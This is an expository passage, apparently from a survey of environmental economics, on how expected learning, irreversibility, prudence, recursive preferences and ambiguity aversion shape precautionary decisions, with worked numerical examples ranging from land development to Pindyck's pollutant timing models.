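It isn't obvious whether buying more machines keeps the firm's options open or closes them. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, gave a formal way to compare positions. One position is more flexible than another if, in every state of the world and for any given cost, a person can move from it to every later position they could reach from the other. Cash is usually more flexible than a house, since its owner can exchange it for a house or shares for a small fee. But some moves are cheaper from a flat in Paris and others from a flat in London, so neither flat is more flexible than the other.

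Jones and Ostroy used this idea to explain why investors hold money when they expect news about other assets. Salanié and Treich found that the explanation depends on limits on how much of each asset an investor can own. Without such limits, and if trading costs depend only on the size of the trade, an investor's later trades don't depend on what she holds now. For example, she might buy ten more shares after good news whether she already has 20 or 50. Expecting news therefore gives her no reason to hold more money now.

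Jones and Ostroy's definition can't show which number of machines leaves the firm more flexible if it compares only the numbers of workers the firm can hire, because those are the same however many machines it has. Narain and colleagues therefore compare the range of output the firm can produce, from the fewest workers to the most. They show that more machines widen this range in exactly the cases where learning leads the firm to buy more, and narrow it where learning leads the firm to buy fewer. On their definition, learning always leads the firm to choose more flexibility, so they conclude that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than Epstein's results suggest.

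Salanié and Treich interpret such cases differently. With more machines, hiring the wrong number of workers is a more expensive mistake, which makes the firm look less flexible. But a well-informed firm makes fewer such mistakes, so it can accept a larger loss from each one. Both interpretations imply the same number of machines and differ only on whether to call the choice flexible. An official told to "stay flexible" therefore can't tell how many to buy.

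*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, also by Fisher, Hanemann and Narain, gives a more useful condition. The irreversibility effect holds if information is worth more to someone with more flexibility. The total payoff with information is the payoff without it plus the gain from having it. If that gain rises with flexibility, adding it can only move the best choice towards more flexibility.

This explains most of the examples above. When a planner can't restore her land, news is worth less to her the more she has developed, so she should develop less. If she can restore it, a study that may reveal a disaster is worth more when she has already developed, and the effect reverses. In the saving example with a risk aversion of 2, news adds more to the wellbeing of someone who has saved little, so expecting it lowers saving. Freixas (1987), in *The irreversibility effect in the choice among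 large projects*, applied a similar idea to projects that a country can build only one after another. He included the information value each project would destroy in that project's cost, and found that the irreversibility effect holds there too.

### Do people respond to expected news?

Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested Henry's result in the laboratory. Students first chose a portfolio, which determined how flexible they would be in a later investment decision. They took less irreversible positions when they expected to learn more before that decision, as the theory predicts. Rauchs and Willinger also ran an experiment on attitudes to risk and talked informally with the students afterwards.

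The experiment suggests that people can recognise the value of waiting for information without being taught the theory. A general liking for flexibility would not explain the result, because it would apply equally when little news was coming. The finding supports using the theory to predict behaviour, such as how investors respond to an expected announcement.

But the experiment can't show that the theorem gives the right advice. Henry derived it from assumptions about what a rational person would do, and it would still follow from them if every student had ignored the coming news. Success in a simple laboratory task also doesn't show that a ministry would respond in the right direction when that direction depends on repair costs or on how willing people are to shift consumption over time.

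## Why can better science tomorrow call for more or less caution today?

In the land examples, today's choice matters later mainly because it limits what the planner can still do. With a pollutant that builds up, heavy use today also leaves people poorer when the research arrives, because even if they could remove all of it, removal would cost them something. Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of better science can therefore change present use even when irreversibility doesn't limit later choices. They called this the precautionary effect, and whether it raises or lowers present use depends on people's attitudes to risk.

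### A product that may be toxic

A consumer uses c₁ units of a free good in the first period and c₂ in the second. A fraction δ of what she used in the first period is still present in the second, so the stock by then is C = δc₁ + c₂. Each unit of the stock does harm x, which comes out of her second-period consumption. She doesn't know x, but researchers will report on it before she chooses c₂. She maximises

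u(c₁) + E[max E[v(c₂ − xC) | report]],

where the inner maximum is over c₂, and u and v measure her wellbeing in the two periods.

Let z = 1 − x be the net benefit of a unit of stock. Her second-period consumption is then −δc₁ + zC. Early use works like a loan, because each unit brings a benefit now and, for any given stock, lowers her second-period consumption by δ. The stock works like a risky investment with return z.

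In Gollier and colleagues' numerical example, the consumer has 100 in each period besides what she gets from the good, and δ is 0.9. The harm is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.15 per unit, so z is either +0.2 or −0.15. After using c₁, she starts the second period with W = 100 − 0.9c₁.

### Better off on average, but less secure

Suppose first that her wellbeing is the logarithm of her consumption, and that she can later remove any residue by giving up one unit of consumption for each unit of stock. Her best choice is to use about 5.6 units now, which leaves W = 95.

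Without a report, she chooses a stock of about 79 and ends up with 110.8 or 83.1, an average of 97.0. Now suppose she expects a report that will move the odds to 60–40 one way or the other. If it is favourable, she raises the stock to 190 and ends up with 133 or 66.5. If it is unfavourable, the good does slightly more harm than benefit on average, so she stops using it, removes the residue and ends up with 95 for certain.

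Her average consumption is now 100.7. That gain of almost 4 is a reason to use more today, just as someone who expects a pay rise can afford to borrow more. But she relies on good news that may turn out to be wrong, so her worst outcome has dropped from 83.1 to 66.5, which is a reason to use less today.

For a logarithmic consumer, the two effects cancel exactly. As long as a report leaves some doubt about the harm, her best stock after it satisfies

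E[z / (W + zC)] = 0.

The fraction (W + zC)/(W + zC) is always 1, so its average is too. Splitting that average into two parts gives

1 = W × E[1 / (W + zC)] + C × E[z / (W + zC)].

The second part is zero, so E[1/(W + zC)] = 1/W. This is her expected marginal utility, the value to her of a little more consumption in the second period, and it is the same after every such report. Her first-period choice therefore satisfies

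1 / (100 + c₁) = 0.9 / (100 − 0.9c₁),

which gives c₁ = 5.56 whether she expects no report or one that moves the odds to 60–40. (If the best stock is zero, her consumption is simply W, and the result still holds. It does not cover a perfect report, because if she knew that every extra unit was a sure gain, there would be no best stock.)

### Why prudence must be twice risk aversion

In other cases, two measures of her preferences determine the outcome. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much she dislikes a gamble. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, which Miles Kimball introduced in 1990, measures how strongly a riskier future makes her want to save.

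For small risks, her best stock is approximately C = E[z] / (A × E[z²]). Let

M = (E[z])² / E[z²].

M is large when the average net benefit is large relative to its variability, whether it is positive or negative. Using the good at the best level raises her average consumption by M/A, and the average squared change in her consumption is M/A². Her expected marginal utility is then approximately

v′ × [1 − M + ½ × (P/A) × M] = v′ × [1 + M(P − 2A) / 2A],

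where v′ is her marginal utility at W. The −M comes from being richer on average, and the term with P comes from the greater uncertainty. The ½ is the usual one in a second-order approximation, and it is why prudence has to be twice risk aversion to outweigh the gain in wealth.

Better information raises the average of M because M is a convex function of her beliefs. If P is greater than 2A, this makes future consumption more valuable at the margin, so she should use less of the good today; she should use more if P is less than 2A. Gollier and colleagues proved that, for small risks, learning reduces present use if and only if P ≥ 2A. The same condition applies to risks of any size with only two possible outcomes.

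Strong risk aversion makes learning less likely to justify caution because a very risk-averse person uses little of the good even after a favourable report. Doubling her risk aversion, A, halves her average gain but divides the squared change in her consumption by four, so news adds relatively little to her risk.

If relative risk aversion is constant at γ, as in Epstein's example about saving, then at a consumption level of w,

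A = γ/w and P = (γ + 1)/w.

P is then at least 2A when γ is 1 or less. The threshold is the same as in Epstein's example because reducing early use is a form of saving.

In the numerical example, her first-period choice satisfies

(100 + c₁)^(−γ) = 0.9 × F × (100 − 0.9c₁)^(−γ).

Being able to use the good in the second period multiplies the marginal value of her future wealth by a factor F. The higher F is, the less of the good she uses today.

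| γ | F, no report | F, 60–40 report | Present use, no report | Present use, 60–40 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.010 | 1.030 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.985 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

The approximation gives almost the same factors. The report raises the average of M from 0.020 to 0.056, which implies an F of 1.028 for γ = 0.5 and 0.986 for γ = 2. (The table lets the consumer push the stock slightly below zero after bad news, as the reversible model strictly allows. Ruling this out changes 1.030 to 1.029.)

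Economists usually accept that richer people worry less about a gamble of a given size. This requires only P ≥ A, a weaker condition than P ≥ 2A. Someone whose aversion to a given gamble doesn't change with wealth has P = A, so learning leads her to use more of the good now.

Bourlès, in *Prevention incentives in long-term insurance contracts*, found that the comparison of P with 2A also affects how much effort insured people put into preventing losses when their later contract terms depend on earlier outcomes.

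### Preferences outside the standard family

For risks that are neither small nor limited to two outcomes, Gollier and colleagues got a definite answer only for preferences with hyperbolic absolute risk aversion (HARA). These have the form

v(w) = (γ / (1 − γ)) × [η + w/γ]^(1 − γ),

where η is a constant. Their defining property is that risk tolerance, 1/A, changes in a straight line with wealth:

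1/A = η + w/γ.

The family includes constant relative risk aversion (η = 0), constant absolute risk aversion (as γ approaches infinity) and quadratic utility (γ = −1). Learning reduces present use if γ is between 0 and 1, increases it if γ is above 1 or negative, and has no effect when utility is logarithmic (γ = 1).

HARA preferences simplify the analysis because the best stock equals the consumer's risk tolerance at W multiplied by a number that depends only on her beliefs. This separates the effect of news from the effect of her early use. With other preferences, the same news can affect a richer person's response differently from a poorer person's.

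Gollier and colleagues proved that for any utility function outside the HARA family, better information reduces present use in some situations and increases it in others. For example, someone whose wellbeing from wealth w is √w + ln w satisfies P ≥ 2A at every level of wealth but falls outside the family. Learning about a two-outcome risk will never lead her to use more of the good now, but learning about some risks with three or more outcomes will.

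Salanié and Treich later included HARA preferences among the special cases in which the direction is clear. They also showed that in other cases the direction remains ambiguous even if reports can change beliefs only slightly.

A regulator is unlikely to know whether a population's risk tolerance follows a straight line, but she may know something about the range of possible harms. If the main question is whether a product is toxic or nearly harmless, the two-outcome result applies and she need only compare P with 2A. If the harm could be anything from trivial to catastrophic, that comparison may not be enough.

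### When nobody can remove the residue

So far the consumer has been able to remove the stock left from the first period by choosing a negative c₂. Gollier and colleagues next required c₂ to be zero or more, so the stock can fall only through natural decay. After bad news, she may wish she had consumed less in the first period.

Suppose an unfavourable report moves the odds to 70–30 in favour of the greater harm. Each unit of stock will then do 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1.15 = 1.045 of harm on average. Removing the 0.9 left from one unit of early use would cost 0.9, but leaving it in place does 0.94 of harm on average. The irreversibility effect arises because this difference of 0.04 makes early use less attractive, and better information makes her more likely to face it.

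If P is at least 2A, the irreversibility and precautionary effects both favour caution. Learning then reduces present use if preferences are HARA, the risk is small, or the risk has two outcomes. The same holds when users cannot stop all at once, as long as each extra unit used today forces no more than δ extra units of use later.

If P is below 2A, the two effects work against each other. Gollier and colleagues simulated reports that left the odds anywhere from 50–50 to 70–30. For γ = 0.5, the most informative report lowered present use from 10 to 4 without the irreversibility constraint and to less than 2 with it. Solving their equations for all three values of γ gives the following figures.

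| γ | No report | 70–30 report, removable residue | 70–30 report, permanent residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

In the middle column, the consumer can remove the whole stock but cannot reduce it below zero. Without that limit, the 3.9 would be 2.3, so Gollier and colleagues appear to have applied the same limit to get their figure of 4.

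In the logarithmic case, learning calls for caution only because the residue is permanent. For γ = 2, permanence offsets most of the increase in present use from learning. Whether learning raises or lowers present use can also depend on the quality of the report. Gollier and colleagues found that a slightly better report lowered present use when it moved the odds to about 57–43, but raised it when it moved them to about 67–33.

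They doubted that a strict limit of this kind was the main problem with greenhouse gases. In their view, people who emit too much today are unlikely to want negative emissions later but will have to make much deeper cuts. If so, the precautionary effect matters more than the irreversibility effect, and attitudes to risk are harder to ignore.

### Harm that does not reduce consumption

The condition P ≥ 2A also depends on treating harm as a loss of consumption. This makes sense for flood damage or medical bills but is less convincing for a lost species or a painful disease, which reduce wellbeing without making people poorer.

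In the 2013 version of their survey, Courbage and colleagues compare this approach with a model by Ulph and Ulph that subtracts the harm directly from wellbeing. In that model, learning can raise present emissions if the benefits of use and the harm are both quadratic.

A simplified version shows why. Let wellbeing from second-period use be a × c₂ − c₂²/2, where a is a constant, and let a stock C reduce it by θC²/2. Once people know θ, they choose C = (a + δc₁)/(1 + θ). The future cost of a little more early use is then

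δ(a + δc₁) × θ / (1 + θ).

Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Without news, people act on the average of 1, and the last fraction is ½. With perfect news, the fraction is 0 or ⅔, which averages ⅓. The prospect of news therefore reduces the expected harm from early use by a third. If people learn that the harm is severe, they will cut their later use sharply, which limits the extra harm from their earlier use.

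The argument that learning justifies more early pollution depends on people being able to cut back later. If later use were already zero, they could not reduce the stock any further, and early use would do more harm.

### Does relative risk aversion above 1 defeat the principle?

In 2000, Gollier and colleagues noted that econometric estimates of γ ranged from 0.1 to 100, and that γ would have to be around 30 to explain why investors have earned so much more on shares than on safe assets. If γ is above 1, the prospect of better science is a reason to use more of a suspect product now, unless irreversibility outweighs this effect.

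One argument for P ≥ 2A uses a measure of risk aversion, −v″/(v′)², that Gérard Debreu and Tjalling Koopmans proposed in 1982. P is at least 2A exactly when this measure does not rise with wealth. Gollier and colleagues thought this might be one of the best reasons to accept the condition. The argument makes the condition look natural but doesn't show that real people satisfy it.

High estimates of γ therefore weaken the claim that expected learning is by itself a reason for caution, but they do not justify carelessness. In the numerical example without a report, the total stock falls from about 152 to 40 as γ rises from 0.5 to 2. The more risk-averse consumer expects much less exposure to the product, even though the prospect of a report leads her to use slightly more of it now.

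The effect can also be too small to matter. With γ at 30, she would use only 0.20 units now without a report and 0.24 with a 60–40 report, an increase of about a fifth but just 0.04 units.

Other arguments for the precautionary principle do not rely on γ. If today's choice affects the future only by reducing the options available then, the prospect of learning favours keeping those options open whatever people's attitude to risk. Courbage and colleagues derive this result for a model with a continuous choice and cite related work by Gollier and Treich (2003). The assumption may be a reasonable approximation for a planner deciding how much forest to clear, but it leaves out the direct effect of past exposure to a chemical already accumulating in people's bodies.

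The cap on risky actions that Martimort and Guillouet studied is instead meant to deal with decision-makers who may not keep to their own plans. Aversion to unknown probabilities may be another reason for caution.

Gollier and Treich judged in 2012 that the general advice to stay flexible has a weak economic basis. One effect they pointed to was that people want to transfer more wealth to a more uncertain future, which favours caution. But people also expect to be better off once they can use the new knowledge, and in the model this favours more use now.

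### Disliking risk or disliking uneven consumption?

As in Epstein's saving example, γ has so far measured both dislike of risk and reluctance to shift consumption between periods. Someone could have one trait without the other. A cautious investor may be happy to live cheaply for ten years and comfortably afterwards, while a gambler may want the same income every month.

Economists separate the two with recursive preferences, which first convert a risky future into an equally good certain one and then weigh that against the present. Let γ now measure only risk aversion, and let ρ measure reluctance to shift consumption over time. (The elasticity of intertemporal substitution is 1/ρ.) In Gollier and colleagues' model, let G be the certain consumption that the consumer considers as good as one unit of second-period wealth with the opportunity to use the good. The factor F becomes

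F = G^(1 − ρ).

Better information can't lower G, because she can always ignore the report. As long as the residue is removable, F therefore rises with better information when ρ is below 1 and falls when ρ is above 1. Risk aversion affects the size of the change but not its direction. In the standard model, ρ and γ are the same number, so the condition γ < 1 was really about shifting consumption over time.

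The numerical example can show both mismatched cases, using the 60–40 report.

| Risk aversion γ | Reluctance to shift consumption ρ | Present use, no report | Present use, 60–40 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 10.8 | 10.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

Expecting to learn more makes the first consumer, who dislikes risk, more cautious, and the second, who is more tolerant of risk, less cautious. Narain and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated saving decisions.

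Estimates of γ from insurance or share prices mostly reflect attitudes to risk, so a high estimate doesn't settle how expected learning affects present use. That effect depends on how willing people are to accept lower consumption now in return for more later. Economists disagree about whether 1/ρ, which measures this willingness, is above or below 1. For a pollutant that accumulates over generations, the choice of ρ is also partly ethical, because it determines how much a government minds if one generation is poorer than the next.

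Even so, ρ is not a complete rule. The formula for F applies when the report and the harm both fall in the second period. Over a longer horizon, people with recursive preferences may also care about when they learn the news, even if they can't act on it. Courbage and colleagues note that almost all the research on better information assumes expected utility, and that under some alternatives information can have negative value. G could then fall if a better report is expected, and even ρ below 1 would not guarantee more caution.

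## What changes when the probabilities themselves are unknown?

The theorems so far all assume that the planner has a probability distribution. Henry and Henry (2002), in *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle*, object that governments invoke precaution where the evidence doesn't support such a distribution. Their main example is the IPCC's 2001 report, which projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. The range came from running six emissions scenarios through several climate models, and Henry and Henry argue that nobody could attach probabilities to it.

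Economists use the term ambiguity for uncertainty in which the evidence does not justify any single probability distribution. Ambiguity is not total ignorance, since the IPCC's range still rules out many values.

Henry and Henry prove that a planner who considers only actions with scientifically established odds does worse than one who considers them all. This follows trivially, as they admit, because the first planner has fewer options. In their example, a country that burns coal could switch to gas, which would just break even, and could also pay for research into carbon-free power. Nobody knows the odds that the research will succeed, so the first planner ignores it. Suppose that emissions from gas would do 100 of damage if they turn out to matter, and that the lowest plausible probability that they matter and the research succeeds is 10 per cent. Research that costs less than 10 is then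 worth paying for even at the most pessimistic odds, so precaution here favours trying something new.

### Betting on an urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are blue or green in unknown proportions. A person bets on the colour of a ball drawn from the urn and wins 100 if she is right. Most people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "blue or green" than on "red or green", choosing the bet with known odds each time. No single probability for blue fits both choices, because the first implies that blue is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely.

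Two models allow for this behaviour. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's (1989), a person judges each action a by the worst distribution P in a set M that she finds plausible:

max over a of min over P in M of E_P[u(a)].

In the smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), she gives each distribution a weight μ(P) and applies a concave function φ, which penalises actions whose expected payoff varies a lot between distributions:

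max over a of Σ μ(P) × φ(E_P[u(a)]).

### Developing land at unknown odds

In the land example, development brings an early benefit b and later either a gain of 40, with probability p, or a loss of 50. Developing now is worth b + 90p − 50, and waiting for perfect news is worth 40p.

Now suppose b is 25 and the planner knows only that p is between 0.4 and 0.8. At p = 0.6 she would develop, because developing is worth 29 and waiting is worth 24. In the worst case, where p is 0.4, developing is worth 11 and waiting is worth 16, so a planner who judges each choice by its worst case preserves the land. The smooth model gives results in between. If she puts equal weight on 0.4 and 0.8, the two choices are almost tied when φ is the logarithm, and waiting is better if she is more averse to ambiguity than that.

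Ambiguity favours waiting here because someone who develops now could lose 50, while someone who waits can only miss a gain. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, found the same in a two-period model of a firm with a patent. More ambiguity lowers the value of building a factory now by more than it lowers the value of waiting.

*Quasi-option value and hard uncertainty* (Basili, 1998) and *Quasi-option value under ambiguity* (Basili and Fontini, 2005) extended quasi-option value to such beliefs. Basili and Fontini found that it is positive and makes delay more valuable. But a lower quasi-option value does not always mean a weaker case for waiting. With the original early benefit of 10, moving from p = 0.6 to the worst case lowers quasi-option value from 20 to 16 but raises the advantage of waiting over developing from 10 to 20.

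A worst-case planner may also preserve the land when she expects no news. With b = 10, developing now is worth −4 in the worst case, while never developing is worth zero. This argument for caution doesn't depend on learning, unlike those in the earlier theorems.

### When waiting is the ambiguous choice

Suppose instead that b is 10 and the planner knows that p is 0.6, but not how likely a perfectly reliable study is to finish in time. As before, she should wait if the study's chance of finishing in time is above one half. But if she knows only that this chance is between 0.3 and 0.9, waiting is worth 10 in the worst case and developing now is worth 14, so a planner who judges each option by its worst case develops at once.

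Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, give an example of a very impatient investor, with a discount factor of 0.2. His project costs 145 and is worth 100 today, and its value rises or falls by half each period. After one rise the project is worth 150, so investing brings a profit of 5. After a second rise, the profit would be 80. With even odds, waiting is worth 0.2 × ½ × 80 = 8, so he waits. If he thinks the chance of a rise could be as low as a quarter, waiting is worth only 4 to him, so he invests after the first rise.

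Miao and Wang proved in general that ambiguity aversion leads to earlier action if acting brings a known payoff and only the payoff from waiting is ambiguous. Nishimura and Ozaki's firm still faces uncertain profits after it invests. The two papers reach opposite conclusions about timing because their assumptions differ, so they don't contradict each other.

The plant from the earlier discussion of reversal costs illustrates both results. It costs 100, none of which its owner can recover, and she should open it when yearly revenue reaches 8. That assumes she is sure revenue has no trend. Suppose she now thinks it might drift up or down by as much as 2 per cent a year. If she plans for the worst, Nishimura and Ozaki's equations raise the threshold to about 9.5. But if she would receive the project's value as a lump sum on the day she invests, the same pessimism lowers the value at which she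 should invest from 200 to about 158.

*Irreversibilities and the Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy under Knightian Uncertainty* (Asano, 2005) models a government that can pay a fixed cost to end emissions. The damage from each unit of pollution changes randomly over time, and the government should act once that damage reaches a threshold. More risk raises the threshold and so delays the policy. More ambiguity lowers it, because damage grows faster in the worst case. Asano proved this result only under a condition on the parameters, but rearranging his formula shows that it holds throughout his model. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, volatility of 20 per cent, natural decay of 1 per cent a year and no expected trend, allowing for growth in damage of up to 2 per cent a year roughly halves the threshold.

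These timing models leave out an important kind of learning. *Robust Investment Decisions and The Value of Waiting to Invest* points out that they hold the range of possible growth rates fixed, so the firm never narrows that range, however long it watches its profits rise and fall.

### Does a cautious regulator do more research?

*Risk Assessment under Ambiguity* (Heyen, Goeschl and Wiesenfarth, 2015) compares two regulators who each choose how much to spend on research before making a decision. One gives two possibilities equal odds, while the other considers any probability from 3/8 to 5/8 and plans for the worst.

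In their first example, either cucumbers or sprouts have caused an outbreak of food poisoning. Banning the right vegetable brings a net gain of €500 million, and banning the wrong one loses the same amount. In the second, approving a new pesticide gains $500 million if it is harmless and loses $500 million if it is not, while refusing approval brings no gain or loss. The figures are illustrative. The table gives the expected net benefit, in millions, of each level of research.

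| Research | Outbreak, equal odds | Outbreak, worst case | Pesticide, equal odds | Pesticide, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 261 | 197 | 103 | 48 |
| Medium | 322 | 295 | 106 | 46 |
| High | 310 | 299 | 73 | 11 |

The worst-case regulator does more research than the other on the outbreak but less on the pesticide. After a weak study she still has a wide range of beliefs and must act on the least favourable one, which makes better research more valuable to her. But research on the pesticide is useful only if the product is harmless, and she puts the chance of that at 3/8. Heyen and colleagues conclude that a precautionary mandate often leaves the regulator less informed, so she may approve more harmful products by mistake. They suggest that a separate body could decide how much research to do.

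### Plans that people will not keep

Ambiguity aversion creates a further problem when people learn. Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn, and a woman must bet on either "blue or green" or "red or green". She will hear whether the ball is green before she chooses. A green ball wins either way, so her choice matters only if the ball isn't green. Before she hears, she plans to bet on "blue or green", which has a known two-thirds chance of winning.

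She then hears that the ball is not green. If the urn holds n blue balls, the probability that this ball is blue is n/(30 + n), which could be anything from 0 to two thirds, so the probability that it is red could be anything from one third to 1. At worst, a bet on red is worth 33.3 and a bet on blue is worth nothing, so she abandons her plan and chooses "red or green".

If she foresees this, she would rather not hear the message. Without it, she would choose "blue or green", worth 66.7, but after hearing it she would end up with "red or green", which today is worth only 33.3 in the worst case. She would therefore pay up to 33.3 to avoid free information. An expected-utility maximiser would never do so, because she could ignore the message.

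The same problem can destroy the value of an open option. Suppose an irreversible step would give her a sure 50 now. Waiting would be better if she could commit to her plan, but she can't, so she takes the 50.

Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2024), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, found a similar pattern in a model of how long to gather evidence before an irreversible action. With modest ambiguity, a worst-case decision-maker tends to gather evidence for longer than a Bayesian, who uses a single probability distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule. With high ambiguity, she may stop too early in order to prevent herself from going on too long. In *Underreaction and dynamic inconsistency in communication games under noise* (2023), a company plans how to respond to sales advice that may be wrong. Once the advice arrives, the managers prefer to change production by less than they had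 planned.

### Ways to restore consistency

Epstein and Martin Schneider dealt with the conflict in 2003 by restricting the set of beliefs. Their condition, called rectangularity, requires the set to include every combination of a plausible probability for the news and a plausible belief after it. The planner's worst case today is then the same as the one she gets by taking the worst case after each message and working backwards:

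min E[x] = min E[min E[x | news]].

Miao and Wang's model is recursive in this way, and Asano uses the same condition.

In the urn, however, meeting the condition means ignoring something she knows. The probability of green could be anything from 0 to two thirds, and so could the probability of blue if the ball isn't green. The condition requires her to allow every combination of the two, so the probability of red ranges from one ninth to 1, although she knows it is one third. "Blue or green" is now worth nothing in the worst case, so she chooses "red or green" from the start. She keeps to her plan, but she no longer makes the choice the theory was meant to explain.

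In *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017), a recursive planner who is assumed to keep to her plans still gathers no evidence if ambiguity is large enough. Unlike the timing models with fixed ranges, Epstein and Schneider's later model in *Learning Under Ambiguity* lets people's confidence change along with their beliefs as they learn.

Another approach is to change how she updates. She could keep only the beliefs that made the news most likely. After hearing "not green", she would then assume that all 60 unknown balls are blue and stick to her plan. But one draw is weak evidence for that assumption. Kovach (2021), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, proposes a compromise that drops only the beliefs under which the news was too unlikely.

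*Ambiguous Persuasion* (2020) discusses two further options. Hanany and Klibanoff described updating rules that make people stick to their original plan. The drawback is that two people with the same evidence and the same remaining choices may act differently because they once had different plans. Siniscalchi studied people who value commitment because they foresee that they will change their minds. This approach works only if they have some way to commit.

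In Truman Bewley's model, a person ranks one action above another only if it is better under every plausible probability distribution. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) discusses a result that such rankings stay consistent when she updates each distribution separately. But they often leave pairs of actions unranked, and using a worst-case rule to rank those pairs can reintroduce inconsistency.

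### The Bayesian reply

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that aversion to information is a reason to reject the theory. In their view, Ellsberg's subjects were misapplying a habit that protects people when someone may have rigged the odds.

A Bayesian planner uses her best probability even if she finds it hard to justify. In the land example with b = 25, developing now is better if p is above one half, and waiting is better if it is below. She has to choose one or the other, so she may as well ask whether p is more likely to be above or below one half. The worst-case planner also makes an arbitrary judgement when she chooses the range from 0.4 to 0.8. Heyen and colleagues treat the size of that range as part of the regulator's preferences, not something the evidence determines.

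Not knowing the odds can make research more useful, even to a Bayesian planner who isn't averse to ambiguity. If p is certainly 0.6, she learns nothing about her own tract from the result on a similar one. If p is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, a success on the similar tract raises her own probability of success from 60 to 67 per cent, and a failure lowers it to 50.

Two reasonable officials may choose different probabilities, which is the weakness of the Bayesian reply. With b = 25, an official who thinks p is 0.45 would preserve the land, while one who thinks it is 0.6 would develop it.

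The best choice often doesn't depend on which plausible value of p is correct. If p is between 0.4 and 0.8, waiting is at least as good as developing at every value in that range when b is 10 or less, and developing is at least as good when b is 30 or more. Between 10 and 30, a Bayesian who thinks p is 0.6 switches to developing at 20, a worst-case planner waits until 30, and Bewley's planner has no ranking. As in the earlier result, none of the three has a reason to wait if the land can be restored for free, because developing now is then better by b at every value of p.

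## What if the cost of prevention cannot be recovered either?

Caution keeps every option open in the forest examples, but preventing pollution rarely does. A town that builds a sewage plant to protect a lake can't get all its money back if the lake turns out not to need the plant. Climate policy has the same problem on a much larger scale. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and much of the money spent on avoiding emissions can't be recovered either.

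### A lake and a treatment plant

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, studied cases where doing nothing is the irreversible step. For example, sewage feeds algae in a lake and the trout decline. The trout may not return when the pollution stops, because another species may have taken their place. Fisher and Hanemann reasoned that a society can always resume polluting after it has controlled pollution, but cannot revive the lake if it waits too long to act. However, resuming pollution doesn't recover the money spent on the treatment plant.

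Suppose a plant costs 40 and there is no discounting. In the next period the trout will be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability, and the town will find out which before it decides again. If it waits, the lake will be beyond saving by then with probability q. If it builds now and then learns that the trout are worth nothing, it can sell the plant for a share φ of its cost.

Without news, building now is worth 50 − 40 = 10 and waiting is worth 10(1 − q). With news, the values are

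Build now: ½ × 100 + ½ × 40φ − 40 = 10 + 20φ

Wait: (1 − q) × ½ × (100 − 40) = 30(1 − q).

News adds 20φ to the value of building and 20(1 − q) to the value of waiting, so it changes the advantage of building over waiting by 20(φ + q − 1). Fisher and Hanemann define their correction the same way, as the value of information to someone who has controlled pollution minus its value to someone who hasn't.

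Learning favours waiting by 20 if the plant has no resale value and the lake is in no danger yet, and it favours building by 20 if the town could resell the plant at full price and the lake would certainly die. If neither the money nor the lake can be recovered, learning has no effect, and the town should build because building is worth 10, which is more than nothing. In between, learning can weaken the case for building without making waiting the better choice. With φ = 0.3 and q = 0.5, for example, learning favours waiting by 4, but building is still worth 16 and waiting 15.

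### Pindyck's pollutant

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, worked through a similar choice for a pollutant that accumulates. Factories emit 300,000 tons a year, and 2 per cent of the stock decays each year. Each ton in the stock does $20 of damage a year. In ten years society will learn whether that figure will be $10 or $30 from then on, and the two are equally likely. Ending emissions costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable, and the discount rate is 4 per cent.

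Ending emissions now avoids damage worth

300,000 × 20 / (0.04 × 0.06) = $2.5 billion,

a net gain of $500 million. If society waits and ends emissions only after bad news, it avoids $3.75 billion of damage half the time, which is worth

½ × (3.75 − 2) × e^(−0.4) ≈ $0.587 billion

today. Waiting is better by $87 million, but small changes to the assumptions reverse this.

| Assumption changed | Advantage of waiting ($ million) |
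|---|---|
| None | 87 |
| Pollutant decays at 1 per cent a year | −162 |
| Ending emissions costs $1.8 billion | −46 |
| News arrives after 20 years | −107 |
| Society can recover 90 per cent of the cost | −98 |

Pindyck aptly describes the avoided pollution as a "sunk benefit" that works against the sunk cost, but slower decay doesn't give prevention an option value in this model. It raises the ordinary benefit of ending emissions from $2.5 billion to $3 billion, which makes delay more expensive whether or not anyone learns anything. As long as the cost is completely sunk, only a society that waits can act on the news. In the last row, a society that has already ended emissions can act on it too. If the news is good, it resumes emitting, accepts $1.25 billion of damage and recovers $1.8 billion.

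Society could also make a small cut first. Pindyck considers a version in which each further ton costs more to eliminate than the last. If society can make only one cut, now or in ten years, the best immediate cut is about 108,000 tons a year and is worth $235 million, while waiting is worth $303 million. With his figures, society does better still by cutting about 56,000 tons now and a further 157,000 later if the news is bad. This plan, which follows the policy the IPCC called "act then learn, then act again", is worth about $344 million. The chance to learn and cut again roughly halves the best immediate cut.

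### A threshold for acting

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, let society act at any date while the damage per ton moves up and down at random. With no expected trend, it should end emissions when yearly damage per ton reaches

θ* = [γ / (γ − 1)] × k × r × (r + δ),

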